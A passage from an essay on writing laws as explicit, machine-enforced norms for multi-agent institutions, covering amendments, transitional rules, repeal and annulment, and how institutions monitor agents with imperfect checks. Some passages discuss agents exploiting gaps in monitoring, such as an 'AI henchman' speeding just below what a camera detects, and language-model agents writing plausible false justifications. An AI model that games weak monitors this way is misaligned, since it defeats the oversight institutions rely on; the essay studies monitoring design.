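The small model clearly did better on all three laws when the law was encoded. The lead over the best rival method was widest on the Korean law, which the researchers measured as the most complex. But the Korean result is still too poor for an institution that punishes agents automatically. The system found 80 per cent of the violations, and its F1 score of 55.3 implies that only about 42 per cent of its accusations were correct. Some of the mistakes may have come from how the small model read the facts rather than from the translated law.

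The method also looks better when compared with a small model than with a more capable one. On a test about telemarketing rules, Code-as-Auditor was right 92.0 per cent of the time, but GPT-5 scored 90.7 per cent just by reading the material. For a capable model, the main benefit of writing rules down may be that people can inspect them, with a modest gain in accuracy.

An important strength of the Korean test is that its 406 cases came from published decisions of the country's data protection commission, so a body with legal authority had determined the right answers. Most other evaluations compare a translation with another expert's opinion. The verifier doesn't provide this kind of check, because it is a language model judging a language model's work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can confirm the code is a well-formed decision procedure, but not that the code preserves the statute's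 meaning.

Wiles concludes that developers should encode the law that can be formalised and ought to be executable. He considers tax, financial regulation and data protection manageable, but not constitutional interpretation. The work on Article 6 suggests that whole fields of law are too broad a unit for deciding what to encode. Data protection law contains deadlines that a timer can enforce, but it also requires a judgement about whether consent was freely given, so a designer has to decide provision by provision, and sometimes word by word.

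### Who fixes the interpretation?

Fixing an interpretation answers the objection that a machine cannot work with open texture, but it does not answer Hildebrandt's objection. She accepts that disputes about meaning have to end somewhere, as they do in court every day, but she is concerned about who ends them and whether the people affected can take part. A counts-as rule moves that decision to designers and their legal advisers, who make it when they write the rule.

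In the transplant system, that meeting might include the ONT, hospital managers and programmers, but probably not the seventy-year-old who later ends up at the bottom of the list. In the police case, the forces and the ministry would decide when a refusal counts as "necessary", although informants and suspects have the most to lose.

The designers also interpret a word before any case arises, whereas a court interprets it after hearing what happened to a particular person. They can consult widely and treat everyone alike, which is an advantage over having 25 police regions each interpret the word separately. But if they are wrong, the institution repeats the error in every case until somebody corrects it. Escher and colleagues cite Australia's "Robodebt" system, which charged citizens with false welfare debts. They report that its developers could have used standards presented by lawyers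 and state officials, but chose an efficient design that saved the government money.

Explicit counts-as rules are at least easier to challenge than hard-coded interpretations. If the transplant system contains a rule that ranking patients by expected years of life does not count as discrimination by age, a patient's lawyer can read it and argue that it is wrong. A later section on responsibility discusses who should have the power to overrule the designers.

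An institution can also leave some of a norm's meaning open. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues discuss a norm that police officers should not hold more sensitive information than is necessary for an investigation. They suggest requiring each officer to state how the requested information would contribute to the case. The software could check some of these statements and mark the rest for a person to review.

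The logic of counts-as rules suits this approach because a program may be able to prove that a case falls under a legal concept, prove that it does not, or prove neither. If it can prove neither, the designers have left the question open, and the institution can send the case to a human. The designers would write counts-as rules only for cases on which lawyers agree, such as cars in the park, and leave bicycles to an official.

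The truck on the pedestal would still be a problem, because the program can prove that a truck is a vehicle and would refuse the memorial without referring the case to a person. Referring doubtful cases catches only the doubts that the designers foresaw. The institution therefore also has to let people contest the cases that its software decides without referral.

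## Which design copes best when the law changes?

Aldewereld's main argument against hard-coding concerns what happens when the legislature amends a statute, since even a perfect translation of the old text is then out of date.

In most software development methods, he argues, the law comes in only as an extra requirement when analysts decide what the program should do. It then guides a chain of design decisions, but nobody keeps an explicit record of the rule. When the law changes, developers find it very hard to tell which decisions depended on it, so they have to recheck every design step and verify all the code. An explicit norm stays where somebody can find and edit it, but the institution has to enforce it separately.

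### How a rule gets lost in a program

Suppose a team hard-codes the 30-day deletion norm in a police agent. One developer has the agent delete files once a week if their cases closed more than 20 days ago, so every file is deleted within 27 days. Another developer therefore keeps backups for three more days. The program complies with the law because 20 + 7 + 3 = 30, but the number 30 doesn't appear anywhere in it.

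If Parliament cuts the period to 14 days, a programmer who searches the code for "30" will find nothing. Changing 20 to 4 would satisfy the new law, but the agent would then delete some files only five days after a case closed, which officers might find too soon. So the team would probably prefer to search daily instead of weekly. For this reason, Aldewereld says developers must recheck the design steps as well as the code.

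A careful developer would store the period in one labelled setting and calculate everything else from it. That removes much of the difficulty, and may be enough in a closed system with one good development team. But in an open system, every developer has to notice the amendment and act on it, and the institution cannot inspect the agents to check who has.

Explicit norms depend on a chain of decisions too. When a designer translates a norm frame for ISLANDER, the deadline ends up both in the constraint that the platform checks and in the enforcers' programs. Aldewereld's framework records how the law connects to the constraint and the programs, so a designer can trace what an amendment affects. But someone has to keep that record up to date. If an engineer fixes a fault by editing an enforcer's program directly, the program will no longer match the recorded norm.

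### Three amendments to the deletion norm

Explicit norms save more work for some amendments than for others. The table compares three amendments. The protocol design in the table uses the encryption described earlier, in which the institution destroys the key at the deadline.

| Amendment | Rules built into each agent | Protocols that admit only lawful moves | Explicit norms backed by detection and sanctions |
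|---|---|---|---|
| The period falls to 14 days | Every builder finds and changes whatever relied on 30 days, then retests and reinstalls the agent | Destroy the key earlier; check that no lawful procedure needs the file for longer | Change one number; update the timer and constraints derived from it |
| "Personal data" now includes location | Every builder finds each place where the agent handles locations and applies the rules on personal data there | Find every message that can carry a location; send it through the procedure for personal data; repeat the proof | Add one counts-as rule; make locations detectable; review every norm that mentions personal data |
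| A judge must authorise each transfer | Every builder adds code to request, await and check an authorisation | Add a judge's role, messages, scene and routes; repeat the proof | Add a prohibition, plus the same role, messages, scene and routes; review constraints on the scenes that changed |

Explicit norms help most when the 14-day period changes. One person edits one number, and the institution applies the new deadline to every agent, even if the agent's builders do nothing. If 25 police regions had each hard-coded the period into their own agent, 25 teams would have to search their programs for it.

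The new definition also looks like a small edit. The designer adds the rule

police files : location ⊑ personal data,

and every norm about personal data now covers locations. But the institution can enforce those norms only if it can recognise a location. A field labelled "GPS" is easy. A photograph may also reveal where someone was, and so may a note that a suspect drinks at his brother's bar on Fridays. Someone has to decide which of these count and then find them in files that nobody labelled for the purpose. This work is much the same in all three designs.

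The edit may also change more than the legislature intended. If Parliament widened the definition only for deletion, the new rule would also wrongly affect the norms on who may receive personal data. Felicíssimo, Lucena and colleagues give an example of such a side effect in *An Approach for Contextual Regulations in Open MAS*. A designer who wants a company in Brazil to obey worldwide norms activates two general rules that pass norms down from larger regions to smaller ones. The company then also receives the norms of Brazil and South America. To apply only the worldwide norms, the designer has to write a special rule.

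The judge's authorisation is easy to write as a norm:

FORBIDDEN(sender DO transfer(file) IF NOT authorised(judge, file)).

However, the institution has no judge. Its designers must create the role, verify that whoever takes it on is a judge, and provide a scene for requests and decisions. They must also find out how soon the judge has to answer, and what a force may do in an emergency. *Norms and rules* (2026), an Amsterdam thesis on interpreting legal texts, offers a notation called FLINT that may suit this amendment better than the norm frame, though the designers would still have to build the procedure. FLINT has separate frames for acts, facts and duties, and puts acts at the centre. An authorisation is an act that makes another act lawful, so a designer needs to record who can perform it and under what conditions.

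A new procedure can also disrupt norms that the legislature did not change. *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) uses two forms of condition. The first, uttered(s, w, i), means that someone sent message i in state w of scene s. The second, uttered(s, i), leaves out the state. If the designer rearranges the transfer scene to make room for the judge, they need to check every constraint in the first form that names one of that scene's states. Constraints in the second form are more likely to still work, but they cannot distinguish a message sent before the judge's decision from one sent after it unless they also compare times.

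Explicit norms therefore save little work on the third amendment. Blocking is also the better way to enforce that amendment, because an unauthorised disclosure is hard to undo and a governor can check its own records for the judge's message.

### Duties that are already running

Suppose a case closed on 1 March and the 14-day period comes into force on 20 March. The agent holding the file has obeyed the law so far. Its new deadline depends on a transitional rule, and several are plausible:

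| Transitional rule | Case closed on 1 March | Case closed on 18 March |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 30 days for cases that have already closed | 31 March | 17 April |
| Count 14 days from the day the case closed | 15 March | 1 April |
| Count 14 days from 20 March | 3 April | 3 April |
| Keep the old deadline unless 14 days from 20 March ends sooner | 31 March | 3 April |

Counting from the day the case closed gives the first agent a deadline that passed before the new law began. Counting from 20 March gives it three days longer than the old law did, although Parliament wanted faster deletion. The rule in the last row avoids both results:

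deadline = min(closing + 30 days, max(closing, 20 March) + 14 days).

The amending statute may contain a transitional rule. If it does not, lawyers have to supply one, whichever design the institution uses.

Explicit norms are easy to edit, which becomes a danger here. If somebody simply replaces 30 with 14 on 20 March, the platform will recalculate every deadline and mark the first agent as five days late. An enforcer will take 50 credits from it for missing a deadline that did not exist at the time. The same careless edit in a hard-coded agent would do less damage, because the agent would only delete the file.

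*When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* by King, Dignum and Jonker presents a model that could prevent this. An attempt to change a rule succeeds only if another rule classifies it as lawful. Otherwise the rules stay as they were. The classification can depend on how the change would affect the past. In one example, a government can change a rule retroactively only if the change would not make anyone a criminal at an earlier date who was not already one at that date. This follows the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids criminalising conduct retroactively.

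An institution could apply a similar test to its own norms by comparing the list of past violations before and after each proposed edit. The careless edit of 20 March would add an agent to that list, so the institution would reject it.

The model also covers changes to the power to make rules. In an example from King and colleagues, a monarch orders everyone to paint their fences white, and parliament later removes the monarch's law-making power retroactively, so the order disappears too. In the police case, a court might decide that a ministry never had the authority to edit the institution's norms. The designers would then have to find every edit the ministry had made and every fine that depended on one.

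### Repeal and annulment

Suppose an agent was fined 50 credits for deleting its file late, and the duty to delete then ends on 1 June. Whether the agent should get its credits back depends on how the duty ended. A repeal normally ends a norm from that day on, so the fine stands. An annulment treats the norm as invalid from the start, so the fine has no legal basis and the institution should refund it. Nobody can restore the deleted file in either case.

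An institution that only removed the norm from its list would handle both annulment and repeal badly. After an annulment, it might be unable to identify which fines to refund. After a repeal, it might fail to punish a violation from May that its enforcers had not yet dealt with.

Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part 2008 paper, show that the consequences can be harder to separate. In their example, a 2006 norm classifies anyone with an income below €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature withdraws the first norm retroactively, lowers the limit to €3,000 and entitles needy people to medical aid. Lawyers may argue that a tenant with an income of €4,000 should keep the home she gained under the old norm, but that her old classification should not entitle her to medical aid. A program that erased every effect of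 the old norm would evict her, while one that kept her classification would give her medical aid that the legislature meant for poorer people.

The first attempt was to adapt belief revision, the branch of logic that studies how a reasoner should give up a belief. One method works out everything that follows from a set of rules, removes a conclusion, and builds new rules from whatever is left. The results can be absurd. Suppose people with high incomes pay the top rate of tax, and Nino has a high income. If the method removes the statement that Nino has a high income, it keeps the conclusion that the top rate applies but loses the condition, so the new system taxes everyone at the top rate.

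In the second part, Governatori and Rotolo keep dated versions of the whole legal system instead. Each version has its own timeline, so a program can ask whether a norm was in force on one date according to the law as it stood on another. If a court annulled the deletion norm on 1 June, the answers would be:

- norm on 25 March, according to the version of 25 March: in force;
- norm on 25 March, according to the version of 1 June: not in force.

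After a repeal, both answers would be "in force". The earlier version shows what an agent had to do at the time, and the later one shows whether a fine should stand. The model also includes meta-rules, which create or change other rules, and specifies whether each conclusion holds only at one moment or persists into later versions.

Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, later gave a more favourable assessment of belief revision, showing that some of its methods can capture important aspects of repeal and annulment under certain restrictions. With either approach, an institution needs more than a list of its current norms. The norm frame has no field for the dates on which a norm came into force and ended, so a designer would have to add them and link every fine to the version of the norm under which it was imposed.

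### When old and new norms conflict

A legislature sometimes changes norms without identifying them. Governatori and Rotolo call a change implicit if a new norm alters the system only because it is incompatible with an old one. For example, Parliament might order police forces to keep all location data from murder cases for ten years without mentioning the existing duty to delete personal data. Nobody would have told the designers to edit the deletion norm, and an agent could not obey both norms.

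Designers can settle such conflicts by giving one norm priority, and the priorities can also change over time. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of the 2007 water restrictions in South East Queensland, which generally banned people from watering their gardens. Odd-numbered houses could water on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, so their permission outranked the ban on those days only. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, 2005) had already studied conflicts between dated changes to norms. But the logic only applies the priorities that designers give it. Lawyers often prefer the later law, but they may also prefer the more specific one, and the two principles can conflict.

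In a thesis on electronic institutions for business contracts, Lopes Cardoso lets more specific norms override general ones so that the same framework suits different contracts. This works well for terms the parties are free to vary, but two police forces should not be able to agree to ignore the deletion duty.

Before putting an amendment into effect, designers can also check whether compliance is still possible. The method that Esteva and colleagues published in 2004 takes the institution's scenes and norms and searches for one complete conversation in which nobody violates a norm and every obligation is fulfilled. If it finds one, the institution is consistent. The search needs a finite list of possible values for each variable, such as the agents' names and the prices they may offer, or it might never end. Even with finite lists, the worst-case search grows exponentially with the number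 of variables. Ten variables with 20 possible values each have about ten trillion combinations.

The check requires only one compliant conversation, which is a low standard. Suppose the designers add the ban on unauthorised transfers but forget to create a judge who can authorise transfers. No force can then lawfully share a file. The institution still passes the check if an agent can enter and leave without asking for anything, because that visit complies with every norm.

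The designers also need to know whether a force with good reason to receive a file can still get it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the more general problem of checking whether a system will have the properties its designers want once it enforces a set of norms. They note that such checks require more computation when the norms are more expressive. Designers who want to repeat the check after every amendment therefore have a reason to keep the notation simple.

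If the institution no longer complies, software can also suggest repairs. In *Governing Governance*, King (2016) developed a method that looks for the smallest additions, deletions and changes to an institution's counts-as rules that would make it comply with higher-level law, such as a European directive. This keeps the institution close to its designers' original intent. But the smallest edit may evade the law's purpose, so a lawyer should choose among the suggestions. After the amendment on location data, for example, the smallest edit might be to stop classifying phone records as locations rather than to start deleting them.

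### Changing the rules while agents are at work

*Contextualizing Normative Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Felicíssimo, Chopinaud and Briot, 2008) criticises an older approach, law-governed interaction, because systems that use it cannot change their norms without stopping. In that approach, a group of agents works under a fixed law that must exist before they join. The paper's own system, DynaCROM, keeps all the norms in one ontology, a structured description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. Each norm belongs to an environment (such as a country), an organisation, a role or an interaction between roles. A program repeatedly reads the ontology, works out which norms apply to each agent, and sends the agent any changes.

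In the worked example, an American manufacturer wants to buy computer parts. A supplier, IMD, offers a set for $1,144.80, after a cash discount and Virginia tax. IMD then adds a norm that gives a further 10 per cent off parts bought together, and the price falls to $1,030.32. The buyer's agent learns of the new norm without anyone restarting the system.

The example is meant to show that an update can change an agent's decision, but it contains an arithmetic error. Felicíssimo and colleagues give a rival's price as $1,090, which would have made IMD the more expensive supplier before the update. The price calculated from their own figures is $1,232.50, so the agent should have chosen IMD even before the update. The example still shows how an update reaches an agent.

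An agent receives these updates only if its builder has installed DynaCROM's software in it, and an open institution cannot assume that every builder will. Some agents will therefore break the new law unintentionally because they still follow the old one. After the first amendment, an agent built for the 30-day period would keep its files too long and lose credits every time, until its owner noticed. An institution could reduce this problem by announcing amendments in advance and requiring each agent to confirm on entry which version of the norms it follows. This would identify outdated agents, but not agents that gave a false answer.

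Outdated agents are more dangerous after the third amendment, because an agent whose rules don't include the judge will try to send files directly. Even an institution that normally uses sanctions has good reason to block unauthorised transfers until visiting agents are updated.

### Has anyone measured the savings?

Nobody seems to have measured how much work explicit norms save in an agent institution. Felicíssimo and colleagues show that DynaCROM can update norms in a running system, but they do not compare the effort this takes with the effort of changing hard-coded norms. The immigration law case studies in *Norms and rules* show how to extract rules from legal texts, but this is only part of the work an amendment creates.

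Tax and benefit offices would be a good place to look for evidence because they regularly have to apply new rates and conditions. But even there, there seems to be no published comparison of how long the same amendments took when the rules were kept separate from the program code and when they were written into it.

In a fair test, two teams would each make several amendments to the same program, one working on a version with explicit rules and the other on a version with hard-coded rules. Researchers would count the hours and the mistakes, including changes to behaviour that the amendment should have left alone. They should also count the work of building each version, because an institution with explicit norms needs a notation, a monitor and enforcers before the law ever changes. That work may not be worthwhile for a rule that changes once in twenty years.

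Without such a test, the case for explicit norms rests on reasoning about how software works. That reasoning is persuasive for deadlines, rates and other values that change often and appear in many programs, but much weaker for new procedures, where most of the work is outside the norm.

### Agents that read the new statute

When Aldewereld wrote in 2007, agents could not read a statute. A law-following agent built on a language model could now look up the current text before each decision, so its builder would not need to change any code when the period fell to 14 days. Language models can also search an old program for decisions that depended on the previous rule, which makes hard-coded rules easier to maintain than they were then. Both developments weaken his argument about how much work amendments require.

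They help least where the amendment is open to interpretation. If 25 police agents each read that "personal data" now includes location, they may reach different conclusions about the note on the brother's bar. The ANITA researchers had the same difficulty with local interpretations of section 13a. Some agents may also apply the old 30-day period they learned in training. An agent that understands it needs a judge's permission still cannot get it until somebody gives it a way to ask.

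An institution could instead have one model read the amendment and revise the explicit norms for everyone. Regenerating the whole set would be risky, because the output can vary between runs, as it did in the PROLEG experiment, and might alter norms that Parliament had not changed. It would be safer to have the model propose changes only to the norms that the amendment affects, and to have a lawyer compare the old and new versions before the changes take effect. The lawyer needs written norms to compare, so explicit norms are still necessary, although capable language models make them easier to maintain.

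## Can the institution see violations?

A governor that blocks messages can simply check each one as it arrives. An institution that relies on sanctions has to find out whether a norm applied and which agent, if any, broke it. It may miss a violation and leave the harm unrepaired, or report one that never happened and punish an agent that obeyed.

*Monitoring norms*, a 2018 survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, gives the example of a museum that forbids visitors to touch the exhibits. The rule depends on visitors believing that a breach will have consequences, and they have little reason to believe this if nobody seems to be watching. Yet the survey found that most designs for agent institutions treat the monitor as an abstract component, which developers seldom build. It names ISLANDER and AMELI among the systems that often lack a concrete monitor.

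### Five kinds of check

*Norms in Multiagent Systems* (Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2004) sorts checks by two properties. A check is verifiable if a machine can carry it out given enough time and resources, and computational if the machine can do so quickly and with few resources at any moment. The paper derives five classes from these properties. The backup example in the table is invented, and the others come from the paper.

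| Class of check | Example | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to verify at any time | Only a user with full control of a register may appoint regular users | Check whenever necessary |
| Verifiable with added mechanisms | A buyer must bid at least once before leaving the auction house | Keep a note of whether each buyer has bid |
| Verifiable, but too costly to run constantly | No overdue file may remain in any of a police force's backups | Check when the system is idle, on a schedule or at random |
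| Verifiable only by people | An administrator must correct wrong data in a register | Pass the check to somebody with other sources of information |
| Observable only indirectly | Auctioneers must not exchange secret messages | Look for something observable that suggests a violation |

In the auction example, the platform could search the logs of every round each time a buyer wanted to leave, but a yes-or-no note for each buyer gives the same answer with almost no computation. Random checks work like airport security, where staff search only some passengers.

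Software alone cannot tell that a suspect's address is wrong, because it has nothing to compare the address with. A language model could now compare the register with an officer's interview notes, so software can detect more of these errors than it could in 2004. But if the suspect has moved since the interview, the register and the notes will match, but both will be wrong.

One norm can require several kinds of checks. For the deletion norm described earlier, the institution can easily look up whether a case has closed, but it needs a timer to notice the deadline. It can observe only indirectly whether an agent on another force's computer has deleted the file. Designers need to classify each condition in a norm separately, because one condition that nobody can check may make the whole norm unenforceable.

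### Timers, watched actions and alarms

Some checks, such as those on deadlines, need an added mechanism. Suppose an institution has 10,000 files awaiting deletion. An enforcer agent that checked every deadline once a second would make 864 million checks a day. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose a clock trigger, a platform service that sends a signal when a deadline passes. The enforcer would then receive at most 10,000 signals and could ignore each file until its signal arrived.

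Actions need a different mechanism, because an enforcer cannot know in advance when an agent will act. In the paper that introduced the norm frame, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues had already proposed a list of watched actions and an action alarm. They call the list a "black list", although the actions on it may be lawful. An enforcer adds an action to the list, and the platform alerts the enforcer when an agent is about to perform that action, is performing it or has finished. The alarm is fast because it does not check whether the action is legal.

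They show how this works with a norm that forbids an allocator to assign an organ before ensuring that it is compatible with the recipient:

1. An enforcer puts "assign" on the list of watched actions.
2. The alarm alerts the enforcer when an allocator is about to assign an organ.
3. The enforcer looks for a completed compatibility check.
4. If there is none, it informs the board, stops the assignment and records the incident.
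5. When a second alarm signals that the allocator has completed the check, the enforcer lets the assignment resume.

This is close to blocking, because the alarm goes off before the act. But the norm frame for this example has a mistake. The message to the board states that the allocator has assigned the organ, although the enforcer is supposed to stop the assignment. The board might therefore punish an allocator for an assignment that never happened.

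An alarm also works only for actions that the institution has defined and that take place within its reach. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest adding one to the form that officers use to enter a suspect's details, so that submitting the form alerts the enforcer. This alarm would not detect an officer typing the same details into a private spreadsheet.

The law sometimes helps by requiring a record. Dutch rules on registers of serious crime required the system to log data it obtained automatically, unless a ministerial decree provided for this. Data obtained by linking registers were also exempt if somebody had written a report of the link. A monitor that searched only the log would miss those data, so it would also need access to the reports.

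### Turning a need into a record

The rule that an officer should hold no more sensitive data than the case needs is much harder to monitor, because need is not an event that the institution can observe. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues use this rule to introduce the problem of verification. The officer does nothing wrong until he has too much information, and it is hard to determine when that is. They generally advise finding an observable substitute for conditions that nobody can observe directly. Requiring the officer to state a reason, as mentioned earlier, provides one.

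Suppose an officer requests a man's phone records. The form asks for a case number and a reason, and the officer writes that the man called the suspect on the night of a robbery. The institution can now make several checks:

- The software can immediately confirm that the case is open and that the officer is working on it.
- With an index of the people named in each case, it can check whether the man has any recorded connection to the robbery.
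- A supervisor can read the reason if one of these checks fails, or as part of a random sample.
- After the case closes, a reviewer can compare the reason with what the officer did with the records.

The institution still cannot observe the need, but it has a statement that a named person made before he saw the data. If somebody later shows that the statement was false, the institution can punish the false statement, which is easier to prove than a lack of need.

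A written reason is weaker evidence when a software agent writes it, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any request. The case number and the connection to a named person are more useful because the institution can check them against its own records.

A recent Dutch case shows how hard it is to establish afterwards why people searched for information. On 3 March 2026 the justice minister told parliament that about 1,700 police staff had searched for information on the violent death of Lisa, from Abcoude, in many cases probably without needing it for their work (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2026). Dutch News reported that each of them would have to explain the search to a superior (*1,700 police officers accessed files for info about Lisa murder*, 2026).

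The minister later apologised. Dutch News' *Van Weel apologises to police accused of accessing murder case* explains that he had implied all 1,700 had gained access to the case files, when they had only requested information. The documents were available only to officers working on the case. Senior police chiefs also apologised and withdrew a letter they had sent to the 1,700.

The police had therefore blocked the more harmful act, reading the files, but left staff free to search. If the system had asked for a reason at the time, reviewers could have begun with 1,700 written statements instead of arranging 1,700 meetings. But a reason field would not have prevented the false accusation. Preventing it required the people who interpreted the evidence to distinguish between searching for a file and opening it.

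Investigators in New Zealand had a more reliable sign that an officer did not need the data. *Waikato Police officer investigated after misusing Police database while off-duty* (2025), a summary by the IPCA, the country's independent police watchdog, describes an officer who made about 1,700 database queries while off duty over some nineteen months. The police investigation found that only one query was probably related to work.

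Software can easily compare the time of each query with the officer's shifts. This check would miss an officer who looked up a neighbour during working hours, and it would flag the occasional off-duty search made for a good reason. A flagged query should therefore lead to a review rather than an automatic fine.

### Weaken the norm or improve the monitor

Later research examines what an institution can do when its monitor cannot observe everything. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a monitor by the yes-or-no tests it can run on each state of a system. If two sequences of events give the same results throughout, the monitor cannot distinguish them. It can report a norm as "violated", "obeyed" or, when the results fit both a sequence that breaks the norm and one that does not, "undefined".

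In one example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 miles per hour, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it catches every car travelling at 80 but cannot distinguish a lawful driver at 60 from an unlawful one at 70.

The authorities could buy a better camera. Alechina and colleagues work out what to do if they cannot, which is to replace the norm with a weaker one that the existing camera can monitor perfectly. Suppose a prohibition on φ begins when condition c becomes true and ends when d does. The replacement is

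(c, P(φ), d) → (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺).

The minus sign marks the broadest observable condition that guarantees the original one. The plus sign marks the narrowest observable condition that is true whenever the original is. On this road, c and d, the positions where the speed limit begins and ends, stay the same because the camera can observe both. The new norm replaces the condition "driving at 70 or 80" with "driving faster than 70". Anyone who breaks the new norm has also broken the old one, so the institution never punishes a driver unfairly, but it misses everyone travelling at 70. Alechina and colleagues prove that their method misses as few violations as possible without risking unfair punishment. The calculation can be slow, because each extra question may double the number of combinations of answers.

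For an obligation, the method replaces the required act with an observable condition that is always true when an agent has performed the act. In one example, a university requires lecturers to return proper feedback to students. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and some text on each part of the work. If proper feedback always includes a grade, a message without one is certainly a violation.

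An agent can delete a file on time and fail to report it, so an institution that treated a missing report as proof of late deletion might punish an agent that had obeyed the law. The duty to report in the ISLANDER version of the deletion norm is therefore an additional duty, not a weaker form of the original, and the institution should announce it as a separate rule.

Weakening a norm also raises a legal problem, because a designer has no authority to raise a speed limit just because the camera is poor. Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which norms an institution actually enforces, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. An AI henchman would then know that it can drive at 70 without being penalized. A better solution is to keep the statutory limit as the norm and use the weaker version only in the norm frame's detection field, to decide when the institution can impose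 a penalty without further evidence. A person could then investigate suspected violations that the monitor cannot prove.

### What to monitor on a limited budget

If the institution decides to buy better observation, it has to choose what to observe. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, give each monitor a cost and each norm a figure for the harm that a violation does. The aim is to cover the most harmful violations within a fixed budget. Trying every combination of monitors soon takes too long, so they developed a shortcut that repeatedly chooses the norm with the highest value of

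harm from a violation ÷ cost of the extra monitors needed.

The cost leaves out monitors that the institution has already bought. Suppose a police institution has a budget of 10 and wants to detect three kinds of violation:

| Violation | Harm | Monitors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking an informant's name | 100 | Message scanner (6) |
| Using data for the wrong purpose | 30 | Message scanner (6) and usage log (3) |
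| Deleting a file late | 20 | Deletion log (4) |

The institution buys the message scanner first because it has the highest score, about 17. Late deletion initially scores 5 and wrongful use 3.3. Once the institution has the scanner, detecting wrongful use costs only 3 more, which raises its score to 10. The institution therefore buys the usage log next and leaves late deletion unmonitored.

In tests, this method handled almost 300 norms in under a second. The test problems were artificial, and the model assumes that an agent will never commit a violation that the institution can detect. The method cannot help with a violation that no available monitor can detect, such as an officer reading a file aloud over the telephone.

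An institution may be able to infer some of these hidden acts. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) develops algorithms, including an exhaustive search and a faster approximation, that reconstruct unobserved actions from observed ones. For example, if an agent in a third region asks about a detail that appears only in the explosives file, somebody must have disclosed it. But several sequences of events may fit the same evidence, so the institution may not be able to tell who was responsible. In this example, the supplying force, the force that received the file or an officer in either of them could have disclosed the detail.

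Agents that hold the evidence could also have a reason to provide it. *Monitoring and enforcement as a second-order guidance problem* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2020) compares two contracts. One pays $100 with a $9 penalty for late delivery, and the other pays $91 with a $9 bonus for on-time delivery. The supplier earns the same under both, but the choice of contract can affect who supplies the resources for monitoring. A customer who wants to impose the penalty needs evidence that the delivery was late, while a supplier who wants the bonus has a reason to prove it was on time.

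Sileno and colleagues apply the idea to a group of companies whose members must tell one another about cyberattacks. Other members may not know that a company has been attacked, so they cannot easily detect its failure to report. Sileno and colleagues recommend rewarding companies for sharing such information while attacks are still rare and unfamiliar. A reward would help less with data deletion, because an agent cannot prove that it has kept no copy.

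### The cost in privacy

Detecting violations better usually means collecting more information, some of it about people who have done nothing wrong. A reviewer may have to see the data an officer obtained to judge whether it was too much. The officer's stated reason can also be sensitive.

The police protocol described earlier keeps region A's investigation secret from X's corrupt contacts. But if a central monitor recorded that region A had searched for X, a corrupt officer with access to the monitor could discover the investigation anyway.

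Dastani and colleagues warn that a central monitor creates a security risk because it gathers so much information in one place. It is also a single point of failure. Several monitors could each watch part of the system, but they may need to exchange information to detect a violation, which takes time and gives an attacker more messages to intercept. Their survey mentions the wider debate about privacy and surveillance only in a footnote.

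Alechina, Halpern, Kash and Logan suggest paying the agents in an open system to monitor one another. Fees for using the system would fund the payments, rather than fines, because an agent may avoid a fine by leaving and returning under a new identity. They show that this can achieve perfect monitoring in some cases. It might suit a market where everyone can already see the bids. In the police case, agents from one region would have to examine another region's confidential requests, so the monitoring could itself break the rule that officers should see only what they need.

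An institution can limit these risks by logging record numbers instead of the contents of files, restricting who can read the log and deleting old entries. But each limit removes evidence. If the log has been deleted by the time somebody complains, a reviewer cannot compare an officer's reason with what he later did.

### Blaming the right agent

An institution that infers a violation from incomplete evidence may blame the wrong agent. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested how the quality of evidence affects this risk in a simulated mining settlement. Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine face at night, unseen, and the face collapses days later. A tribunal, which is a fixed software procedure, then tries to explain the collapse. The simulation fully records what happened, so the researchers could score every verdict.

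A sabotaged mine face may carry tool marks, but an examiner who already believes the face is failing does not inspect it closely. To track where evidence came from, the researchers added a rule requiring each warning to record the reading it replaced. The tribunal could then distinguish a warning that had appeared overnight from one that had stood for weeks, and a sudden warning led to a close inspection.

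They ran the simulation from eleven starting points, with and without the rule, and obtained 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces each time:

| | Identified sabotage | Left unexplained | Blamed an innocent party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The number of unexplained collapses did not change, so greater caution was not how the tribunal avoided false accusations. The rule cleared innocent inhabitants, but a correct verdict identified only sabotage as the cause, not who had cut the supports. When a later experiment added a truthful eyewitness, the tribunal named the actual saboteur in 16 of 107 verdicts, up from none.

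Poor evidence was hard to notice from the verdicts alone. When the researchers removed the earlier readings from enough of the warnings, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 of 102. Yet the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before, just as decisively, and one routine measure of its health improved. The researchers could see the fault only by examining how the tribunal handled the evidence.

In another test, the tool marks were unreadable. A tribunal that could still use the inhabitants' beliefs about matters such as who had maintained a face blamed an innocent party in 60 of 102 cases. Without access to those beliefs, it left all 102 unexplained. An institution investigating a leaked file should record when and from whom each agent received the information, and be able to conclude that it does not know who leaked the file.

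A separate set of experiments kept the institution the same and changed the programs that controlled the agents. In one, the researchers replaced the original programs with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents had duties such as drawing water and hauling ore, and when an agent claimed to have completed a duty, the institution checked the claim against its own record. The agents made 2,581 such claims over twelve runs, and the institution accepted no false ones.

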